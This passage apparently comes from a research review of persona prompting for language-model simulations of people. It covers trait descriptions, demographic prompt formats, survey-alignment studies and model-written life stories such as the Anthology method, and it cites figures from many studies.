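Wigler and colleagues also suggest that Han and colleagues' prompts were too short. They started from 290 real people who had taken the 60-statement HEXACO test and nine other psychological scales, and put each person's data through three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the scores into a description of about 1,000 words that began "You are someone who" and gave examples of the person's behaviour and typical emotions. It also received some biographical facts and a short note on appearance.
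2. GPT-4.1 played the described person in a 24-question interview about their life.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the HEXACO test for its narrator.

The final scores had an average correlation of 0.750 with the real participants' own scores, measured across people, which is the harder test. The correlation was highest for extraversion (0.825) and lowest for conscientiousness (0.682). For comparison, when people take a longer HEXACO test twice, 13 days apart, the correlations are between 0.86 and 0.92. Other models gave similar results in the second and third steps.

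The researchers checked two simpler explanations. No sentence in the stories closely copied a questionnaire statement. When other models matched each story to one of five personality descriptions with the biographical facts removed, two of those models were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

So a long text does preserve the traits in a detailed description. But the procedure tests only whether the traits are preserved, not whether the participant's questionnaire answers were accurate. If a participant had claimed to be more honest than they are, the description and the story would both present an honest person, and the final score would match the false answer. The procedure also never compares the persona's behavior in a situation with the participant's behavior in the same situation.

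The stories also express traits more clearly than people do. Wigler and colleagues cite a study that recovered traits from 1,409 real people's life stories with a correlation of about 0.40. They caution against comparing the two figures directly, because their stories were written to express a profile. That is also a reason not to treat the 0.75 as a measure of realism.

The one comparison with behaviour used 248 participants who had recorded conversations. Other models rated the life stories and the conversations on ten features, such as warmth, humour and dominance, and for nine of the ten the two sets of ratings correlated significantly. This is some evidence that the personas resemble the participants in more than their questionnaire answers, but it is limited to how people talk, and the biographical facts in the prompts came from transcripts of the same conversations.

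### Bargaining and cooperation games

In games, trait prompts can change choices a great deal. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, had pairs of agents negotiate the price of consumer products. Both agents received the same graded adjectives. The prompt for low agreeableness called each one "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and these are the percentages that ended in a deal:

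| Model | No trait | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Low, in neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

(The paper also gives 40% for Claude with no trait in another place.)

When prompted to be disagreeable, GPT-4o still moved away from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations, nearly as often as with no trait in the prompt, but it hardly ever accepted the other side's offer.

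The last column shows the effect of milder wording. "Unkind" and "selfish" are insults as well as trait words, so Keluskar and colleagues also tried describing the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus". This version still made deals rarer, but by much less, so part of the standard adjectives' effect comes from their hostility. That makes them a poor choice for a negotiator who is meant to be tough but not hostile.

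The same adjectives reduced the number of milestones GPT-4o agents reached from 10.5 to 3.5 in a team research task, but only from 10.9 to 9.5 in a programming task, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The programming teams argued as much as the research teams. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that arguing did less harm to programming because code has to meet fixed technical requirements however badly the agents get on, while a research proposal depends on their discussion. Claude's results hardly changed in either task.

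Sakai and colleagues found that agreeableness was also the trait that mattered most in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the rest at the model's own measured scores. Agreeableness was the main driver of cooperation in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the other traits had little effect. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with higher neuroticism cooperated somewhat less (a correlation of −0.23).

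In one condition, Sakai and colleagues gave each model only its own questionnaire scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o then cooperated more, even with opponents that always betrayed them, and earned less as a result. Scores that only described how the models already behaved should have made no difference, so a line about personality works as an instruction even when it repeats the model's own scores.

The model's own tendencies can also outweigh the persona. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas, including a cynic and a man who thinks only of profit, in a similar game over 160 sessions. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Two of the small open models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, cooperated in every round of most sessions, while two Gemma models varied more.

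These results are easier to reconcile with *The Personality Illusion* if the wording of the prompt matters more than the trait behind it. "Uncooperative" almost directly describes refusing a deal. Being agreeable is less closely linked to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma, and the models were already fairly agreeable.

### The same trait in a different story

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested whether a description has the same effect when an agent's task changes. They built three text games with the same structure. Each has four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. The agent investigates a disease outbreak in one game, looks for the cause of a computer fault in another, and solves a theft in a mansion in the third.

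Each agent received one of ten descriptions of about 80 words, which stayed the same in every game. The descriptions were of learning styles, such as "methodical and thorough", rather than Big Five traits. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS 120B played 1,890 sessions in total.

Compared with the persona, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often agents read, talked and ran tests. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion, probably because texts about these subjects describe people doing those things. The habit was not always useful, since GPT-4o agents that talked more in the disease game were less likely to solve it.

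Personas still made a difference within each story. In the disease game, some of the Llama personas always succeeded and others always failed. But these differences did not carry over between games. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

The descriptions that carried over best named an action the agent could take. "Prefers learning through conversation" suggests talking in any of the games, while a preference for high-level thinking suggests no particular action. Removing the concrete action words from one of the most consistent personas, while keeping its psychological meaning, reduced its consistency across stories by 95%.

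A designer who needs stable behaviour should therefore describe actions in the prompt. The drawback for simulating people is that telling the agent to talk to people first largely determines the result. Not every change in behaviour between stories is an error, since people also vary between situations. The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show how much they would vary.

### Traits that involve ability

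Differences that affect how well people think are harder to simulate. Weatherhead and colleagues studied cognitive reflection (checking one's first intuition). One test question asks how much dirt there is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because a hole is empty, but many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet. A persona with low reflection should make this particular mistake rather than a random one.

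In one study, 473 adults took two short reflection tests, filled in personality questionnaires and answered two written decision problems, one about booking a restaurant and one about taking medication. Personas played by four models then received the same material. Each prompt stated the persona's demographics, Big Five traits, enjoyment of difficult thinking and level of reflection.

The assigned levels accounted for 79% to 96% of the variation in the personas' Big Five questionnaire scores, but the personas did too well on the reflection tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests, including those described as the least reflective. With Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, some personas gave the tempting wrong answers, but 49% to 85% got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of people. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern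 of mistakes across questions.

The written decisions were also too uniform. The researchers coded them for 15 behaviours, such as which sources the person would consult. In every simulation, 8 to 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among the personas than among people.

This makes some uses of trait prompts doubtful even with recent models. For example, a company might test its instructions on personas described as careless readers. Because the model still reads carefully, the company may conclude that everyone will understand the instructions.

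### How much detail to add

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that the main remedy is a more detailed profile. They drew basic attributes from census statistics, had a language model add life experiences, interests and habits, and gave the personas a Big Five questionnaire. They then compared how average scores change with age among the personas and in human surveys, where the pattern is fairly similar across countries. As the profiles became more detailed and realistic, the personas' curves moved closer to the human ones and individual personas gave more stable answers, though each addition helped less than the one before.

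Bai and colleagues chose not to use the standard statistical checks of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. They argue that even human populations often fail these checks, so the checks would hide gradual improvement. Their method can therefore show that the curves are getting closer, but not that a persona's score means the same thing as a person's. The match is also between averages, and only in questionnaire answers, which are the easiest thing for a prompt to change.

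Bhattacharyya and colleagues used other measures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that longer descriptions made the personas more alike. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered as different personas and calculated how far apart the personas were. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was 14.38 when the prompts gave only age and gender, 9.79 when they also gave education, decision style and background, and below 6 for the richest descriptions.

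*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* mainly tests the effect of how detailed a persona is, not whether models reproduce measured traits. In one test, personas were used to predict user behaviour in marketing. Predictions from personas with only age and gender were right 61.80% of the time, compared with 52.66% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.74% for profiles defined by experts.

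Both findings can be true, because added detail can bring a group's average answers closer to the human average while making its members harder to tell apart. Neither result shows how well a persona matches a particular person. The source of the detail matters as well as the amount. Wigler and colleagues' prompts were long, but each was based on one real person's answers to 60 questions, whereas Bai and colleagues' model was given only a few census attributes and made up the rest.

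## Writing demographic attributes into the prompt

A designer who copies a demographic persona from a survey record still has to decide which attributes to include, how to state them and how to give the model the role. Most researchers start from a few standard attributes, although a large survey may record hundreds of other facts about each person.

For the other two decisions, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined prompts from 47 papers and found three common options for each:

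| Decision | Option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the attributes | Plain description | a Hispanic woman |
| | Category and value | a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" |
| | Name | Ms. Garcia |
| Giving the role | Direct address | You are a Hispanic woman. |
| | Third person | Think of a Hispanic woman. |
| | Interview | An interviewer asks about gender, and the interviewee answers "female". |

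Each way of stating the attributes can be combined with each way of giving the role, which makes nine types of prompt. The interview format presents the same few attributes as questions and answers, without anyone having interviewed a real person.

### What the interview format and names change

Lutz and colleagues tested all nine types on five open instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 27B. The personas covered 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic groups with three genders (women, men and nonbinary people).

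In one set of tasks, the models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. The researchers counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). "Heritage" was typical of most non-White personas, "resilience" of Black personas and "faith" of Middle Eastern ones. Names and the interview format each reduced the number of marked words in all five models, and also made the number more equal across groups. Switching from direct address to the third person made little difference.

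Some models also sometimes switched from English to another language when the persona was Hispanic, although every prompt was in English. With a plain description, OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of Hispanic self-descriptions in another language under direct address and 99% in the third person. It wrote none in another language when the prompt used the interview format or a name. But with plain descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B switched language slightly more often in the interview format (12.6%) than under direct address (8.3%).

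These results show that the texts became less stereotyped, but not that they became more accurate. Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison, and they treated differences between groups as a fault, so a persona that never mentioned its background would do very well on this test.

In a second task, which did have human answers, the models answered 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel as members of eight groups, since the data did not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with the group's real answers using the Wasserstein distance. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the scale.

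OLMo 2 7B did best. When the prompt stated the attributes openly, the interview format lowered the model's average distance from real opinions from 0.14 to 0.12. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format, so names did not improve this model's match. Random answers had a distance of 0.25, and two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases. That answer often matched the majority opinion, but the model gave minority opinions almost no probability.

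Names also can't express education or income, and the model may read them differently from what the designer intended. Lutz and colleagues used surnames from the US census, and when given Jeanbaptiste, a surname associated with Black Americans, the model described a history enthusiast from Paris. On this evidence, an interview format that states the attributes explicitly is the better choice for opinion surveys. Names are more useful for free text, where stereotyped language is the main concern.

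### Do demographics predict attitudes?

A better format can only help the model use the information the attributes contain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much information that is. They took ten collections of human judgments, such as ratings of how offensive a comment is, and used regression to test how well facts about the raters predicted their ratings. The facts were mostly demographic, but some collections also included attitudes and behaviour. In every collection, these facts explained at most 10.6% of the variation. Differences between the texts explained much more, but a large part of the variation remained unexplained.

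In the 2012 American National Election Studies, by contrast, facts about the respondents explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes. But these facts again included attitudes and behaviour, so the figure does not show that age, income and race alone predict votes this well.

Hu and Collier then tested whether persona prompts could use this information. They took 600 respondents and 21 questions from the election survey and gave the models two sets of facts about each respondent, making 42 combinations of question and facts. The better the facts predicted people's answers in a regression, the better the personas predicted them, though no model did better than the regression. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, one of the best of these now old models, captured 81% of the variation that regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, the personas often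 explained none.

Adding a persona can also reduce a model's error for reasons unrelated to the individual. When Llama 2 70B rated the toxicity of tweets, facts about the rater reduced its average error from 1.70 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale. In the human data, those facts explained only about 3% of the variation, so the prompt must have done more than help the model tell raters apart. Most likely, it moved the model's ratings as a whole closer to the human average. On the same task, GPT-4 was more accurate to begin with, and adding the facts raised its error slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74.

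Anyone with a small set of human answers can regress those answers on the planned attributes before paying for a simulation. If the attributes barely predict the answers, a persona prompt that contains them is unlikely to predict the answers well.

### Two tests on the same survey

Two 2026 studies used answers from the same 2,596 Americans in the World Values Survey and came to different conclusions about demographic personas. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave the models eight attributes of each respondent: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. If a respondent had not stated an attribute, they left it out of the prompt. They asked 31 questions and counted how often the model chose the same answer as the respondent:

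| Model | Random guessing | No persona | Eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither change was statistically significant. Matches rose for some subgroups and fell for others. With Llama 2, they rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 38.4% to 37.5% for those with higher education. The largest changes tended to be in very small groups. Llama 2's matches fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job, while Qwen3's rose from 33.6% to 39.5% for the four farm owners. Since the researchers drew only one answer per prompt, changes in such small groups are weak evidence about those groups, but they do show that a stable overall score can hide large errors in a subgroup.

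Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that personas did help. Their data included the German part of the World Values Survey and each country's general social survey, and they tested six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 20 questions per survey, they built personas from five attributes and compared six ways of choosing those attributes. All six matched the population's answers better than using no persona. The best method picked the five survey items that correlated most strongly with the answers to the target question.

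The two results can both be true, mainly because the studies measured different things. Suppose half of a population favours a policy and half opposes it. A model without a persona that always answers "favour" matches 50% of individuals, but its answers split 100 to 0 instead of 50 to 50. If personas make the model answer "oppose" for a random half of the people, it still matches only 50% of individuals, but its answers now split 50 to 50. Taday Morocho and colleagues, who measured matches with individuals, would report no improvement, while Fröhling and colleagues, who measured the split, would report a large one.

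One result suggests that some of the gain comes simply from varying the prompt. One of the six methods used the same five attributes for every question in a survey, whether or not they were relevant, and these personas still did better than no persona. Fröhling and colleagues did not test randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from this variation.

Taday Morocho and colleagues used a fixed list of demographic attributes. Fröhling and colleagues could choose from everything in the survey, which in the American data meant 203 attitudes and only 28 sociodemographic items. Half of their questions were the ones respondents disagreed on most, and half were the ones they disagreed on least. Personas worked better on the questions that divided people, while models without personas did better on questions where most people agreed, since one typical answer is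 then nearly right for everybody.

Asking a language model to choose the attributes worked less well than calculating correlations. The choices also varied between repeated runs. On average, Llama 3.3 70B's most frequent choice for a question appeared in only 58% of runs. But calculating correlations requires human answers to the question that the personas are supposed to answer, so the method is useful mainly when an earlier survey asked the same question or a similar one.

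Fröhling and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Giorgi and colleagues in which political ideology influenced the personas' output most and gender least. In that study, stating attributes explicitly worked better than implying them with names.

### What one belief adds

An attitude can be more informative than a list of demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements on subjects such as ghosts, religion, health and gun control from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A factor analysis, which looks for answers that tend to go together, sorted the statements into nine groups. For example, a person who believes in talking to the dead is more likely to believe that souls can leave the body.

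The researchers gave each persona its respondent's demographics, the respondent's rating of one statement, or both, and had it rate other statements. These are the average gaps between the ratings of person and persona, where lower is better:

| Content of the persona | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
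| One belief from the same group | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| Demographics and a belief from another group | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and a belief from the same group | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

Demographics alone helped two of the models slightly and made the other two slightly worse. Adding a related belief helped all four, while adding an unrelated one made little difference or made results worse. For three of the four models, a related belief without any demographics came close to the best result.

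A model could do some of this by repeating the rating in its prompt. To check, Chuang and colleagues stated each belief in two opposite forms, so that the prompt contained both "certainly true" and "certainly false". GPT-3.5's average gap rose only from 1.34 to 1.41, so the model was mostly using the belief's meaning.

The benefit of adding a related belief varied greatly by subject. For GPT-3.5, the added belief halved the gap on ghosts and similar topics, from 2.58 to 1.26, but only lowered the gap from 1.41 to 1.34 on the most partisan political topics. The demographics already included political leaning, so another political opinion may have added little.

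All four models now have successors. The closest later test, by Fröhling and colleagues, also selects attributes by how strongly they correlate with the answer. Its results are in the same direction with some newer models and broader surveys, but it did not measure the effect of adding a single belief to demographics. According to Fröhling and colleagues, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon found in 2023 that a person's three most relevant past opinions worked about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined.

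### Groups as outsiders see them

Even when an attribute is relevant, the model may have learned about the group from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and had 3,200 participants in the United States. Some answered as members of a group, while others answered as they imagined a member would.

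The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all long since replaced. The prompt told each model to speak from the perspective of a person with the given identity, and the researchers collected 100 free-text answers per group and question. They used six similarity measures to test whether the model's answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each question.

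When asked what it is like to have the identity in America, the model gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two questions about political issues, its answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. In tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, identity made little difference to anyone's answers and the effect disappeared.

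For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well think of this first, but it has little to do with a view on immigration policy.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A blind person writing about immigration usually has no reason to mention being blind, so the model cannot connect the opinion with blind people. Text that does mention blindness is often about blind people, and sighted people write much of it. A researcher wants the probability of an answer given that its author is blind, but the prompt produces something closer to the probability of an answer given that the text mentions blindness. Wang and colleagues suggest that White personas have the same problem because White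 people seldom mention their race, so others write much of the text that mentions it.

This explanation suggests names as a remedy, because writers' names appear next to their writing more often than labels for their race do. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often moved the answers for Black men and women part of the way toward those of group members, though Llama 2's answers for Black men were among the exceptions. It helped less for White personas. The remedy is not available for people with impaired vision, one of the groups with the worst results, because they have no typical name.

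### Flattening

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, with all four models giving less varied answers than the human members of each group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. For nonbinary personas, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants' answers varied more, and one described using both "he" and "they".

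The researchers attribute this to training, which they say rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, but that is at best part of the explanation. A model minimizes its prediction error by assigning each continuation its actual probability, so an ideal model would still produce unusual answers at the right rate.

Instruction tuning probably plays a larger part. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how widely base models and their instruction-tuned versions spread probability across answers, on a scale from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (equal across all answers). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27.

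Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers contained as many unusual word combinations as people's, but only because the model was producing nonsense. Its answers still varied less than human answers on the three other measures.

Wang and colleagues found that designers who only want a wide range of ideas, for instance to find possible problems with a new app, do not need demographic personas. Short invented profiles that mentioned details such as pets and favourite meals produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models, and star signs and personality types did well with Wizard Vicuna. These alternatives also avoid some stereotyped language, such as the "Hey girl!" that GPT-4 used to open its answers when playing a Black woman.

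### When a profile moves the answer the wrong way

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether a demographic profile brings a model's judgments closer to those of the group it names. They used 23 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. The human data came from 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. For each text, they scored how closely the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the ratings that members of the group had given, from 0 to 1 (a perfect match).

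Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. Profiles improved the base models' match with every group. In the instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match for White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but worsened it for women, Asian people, Black people and people with a graduate degree. The largest drop came from telling these models to answer as a Black person, which reduced their match with Black raters by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

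The size of the shifts helps explain this. The table shows how far each group's average rating differs from that of all raters, and how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
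| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, showed a difference for women that the human ratings did not, and got the direction wrong for Asian raters. Adding most profiles to the prompt raised the models' ratings. On politeness, this brought them closer to the human ratings because they had been too low without a profile, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. A researcher who looked only at the politeness scores could mistake this improvement for evidence that the models reproduced how the groups differ.

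The comparison relies on few human ratings, only about six per text in total and far fewer from any one group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore confirmed their comparisons between groups using measures that depend less on the number of raters. Which group has the poorest match also depends on the task. On the survey questions used by Lutz and colleagues, the match was closest for Black personas and poorest for White ones.

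### Irrelevant demographics in working agents

Some designers give a persona to an agent whose job has nothing to do with demographics. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested whether this affects the agent's performance. The study gave GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B one of 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. The agents then did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a strategic card game, used a command line and wrote database queries.

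The card game changed most. These are the scores for the personas based on race or origin:

| Persona | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The largest drop was 26.2 points, when DeepSeek-V3 was given the persona of a person from Africa. With the same set of personas, shopping scores changed by no more than 3 points and database scores by less than 3. Household scores changed by up to 6 points, but they are all multiples of 2, which suggests there were only 50 tasks. A 4-point change would then be a difference of two tasks.

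Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to social stereotypes. The card-game scores do not fit that explanation well, because which personas play badly varies by model. The White persona scored best with DeepSeek-V3 and worst with Qwen3.

The baseline is also flawed because it omitted more than the persona. Each persona was introduced in an extra exchange before the task, in which the user assigned the role and the assistant agreed to help, and the baseline left out this whole exchange. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen3, all six personas scored below the baseline, as expected if the exchange itself lowered scores. The exchange cannot explain the 32-point gap between two of DeepSeek-V3's personas, since both included it, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. A better baseline would keep the exchange and assign a neutral role such as "a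 person".

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also found that irrelevant persona details can affect performance. Adding details such as a name or favourite colour significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The models included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are no longer recent.

Newer models may be more stable on questions with one right answer. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using personas with different social and economic backgrounds. The differences between personas largely disappeared, and in GPT-5 the persona explained only 0.04% of the variation. This stability is good for an agent doing a task but a fault in a simulation, because real students' scores differ with their backgrounds.

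## Writing a life story into the prompt

A list of attributes gives a model the groups a person belongs to. A life story adds what happened to the person, how they talk about it and why they made the choices they did. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) includes a story written by a language model. Its narrator, now past 60, grew up poor in the backwoods and remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. The narrator's mother spent the child's allowance on red roses because they cost only 29 cents a stem. The narrator gives an approximate age and describes childhood poverty, but only implies an attitude to money and family, which could matter more for a question about welfare.

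Stories also resemble the text that base models learn from. People write at length about their lives online, but they rarely introduce themselves with a list of census categories. A first-person story should lead a model to continue as the kind of person who would have written it, whereas a demographic label can lead it to answer as an outsider imagines the group would.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, also argue from the psychological theory of narrative identity. According to this theory, people make sense of themselves through an evolving story that connects their past, present and expected future. The theory is about people, so whether a story does anything similar for a language model has to be tested.

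### The Anthology method

Moon and colleagues call their method Anthology. They found too few published autobiographies and oral histories to represent a whole population, so they had a language model write the stories. Later versions changed some of the details, but the procedure has five steps:

1. **Interview a base model.** The prompt contains an open question, "Tell me about yourself", and the model continues with an answer. At a temperature of 1.0, each run produces a different narrator. Moon and colleagues collected about 10,000 stories.
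2. **Filter the stories.** Base models sometimes drift into computer code or start speaking as someone else. In the original version, people read the stories and removed these.
3. **Estimate each narrator's demographics.** The researchers add demographic questions after the story and sample several answers to each. A narrator might come out as female in 90% of the answers and male in 10%.
4. **Match stories to a target population.** Each real survey respondent gets a story whose narrator probably has similar demographics.
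5. **Ask the survey questions.** The prompt contains the story, the respondent's recorded demographics and the questions, one after another. Earlier answers stay in the prompt so that later ones can be consistent with them.

The matching step scores every pair of respondent and story by multiplying probabilities. For respondent i and story j, the score is

w(i, j) = P(dⱼ₁ = tᵢ₁) × P(dⱼ₂ = tᵢ₂) × … × P(dⱼₖ = tᵢₖ)

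where tᵢ₁ to tᵢₖ are the respondent's k recorded attributes and dⱼ₁ to dⱼₖ are the narrator's uncertain ones. Suppose the respondent is a woman over 65 without a degree. A story with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for these attributes scores 0.315, while one with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.432 and is the better match. Greedy matching gives each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if someone else already has it. The alternative uses each story at most once and maximizes the total score.

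Moon and colleagues insist on base models because instruction-tuned ones gave short, evasive answers about their supposed lives. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* reports that instruction-tuned models typically had a perplexity 50% to 100% higher than their base versions on Reddit conversations, meaning they were worse at predicting what people wrote.

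### What Anthology gained

Moon and colleagues compared their stories with two demographic prompts, a short biography and a list of questions and answers. They used 6 to 8 questions from each of three Pew surveys and two models that now have successors. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better, and uses the results for greedy matching:

| Model and persona | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
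|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 70B, story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

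With Llama, the story came closest to the human sample on all three surveys, but its distance was only 3% to 10% smaller than that of the better demographic prompt. With Mixtral, the plain biography did better than the story on two of the three surveys. All the personas were much further from the human sample than the sample's two halves were from each other.

The paper's headline gains are up to 18% in matching people's answers and 27% in consistency, which measures how closely the correlations between answers resemble those among people. The paper reports the same two figures for the difference between well-matched and randomly assigned stories with Llama, so they don't reliably show how much a life story improves on a demographic prompt.

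A life story that doesn't fit the respondent can give worse results than no story. With a randomly assigned story, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with either demographic prompt. The prompt still contained the respondent's recorded demographics, but they followed the life story of someone who might be quite different.

### Longer stories and a harder test

Kang and colleagues replaced the single opening question with an interview of up to ten questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study. The model answered each question with its previous answers in its context, and the full interviews averaged 2,107 words. Longer texts are more likely to contain contradictions, so a second, instruction-tuned model checked every answer. It rejected answers with clear contradictions, such as a narrator who grew up in California but later claims to have always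 lived in another state. It also rejected answers containing stray code or sound credits. Because this check was automated, the researchers could produce about 40,000 stories.

They then chose questions about how American Democrats and Republicans see each other and how each side thinks the other sees it, topics on which insiders and outsiders are known to differ. On one survey, Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points more favourably than Republicans rated it. With Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter base model, a demographic question-and-answer prompt produced a gap of only 0.05. Anthology's shorter stories produced a gap of 1.00 and the interviews 1.02, both well below the human gap.

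The largest improvement the paper reports in Wasserstein distance is 87%. For Democrats on the same survey, the distance was 0.174 with demographics, 0.103 with the shorter stories and 0.080 with the interviews. For Republicans, the interviews were hardly better than the shorter stories (0.136 against 0.137), and with Qwen2.5 72B they were clearly worse (0.140 against 0.083). Most of the benefit on this survey therefore came from having a story at all.

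Story length and filtering made more difference on questions about how the other party sees one's own party. Going from one interview question to ten lengthened the average story from 598 to 2,107 words and brought the answers closer to people's. Filtering out inconsistent stories reduced the distance from people's answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, so a designer who uses long model-written stories should also filter them for consistency.

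Kang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. It first wrote notes on each story from the viewpoint of experts such as psychologists, then reasoned to an answer. Its gap of 1.26 points was closer than Mistral's to the human gap, but its personas were far too alike, so the gap in standard deviations was 3.63, compared with 2.21 among people.

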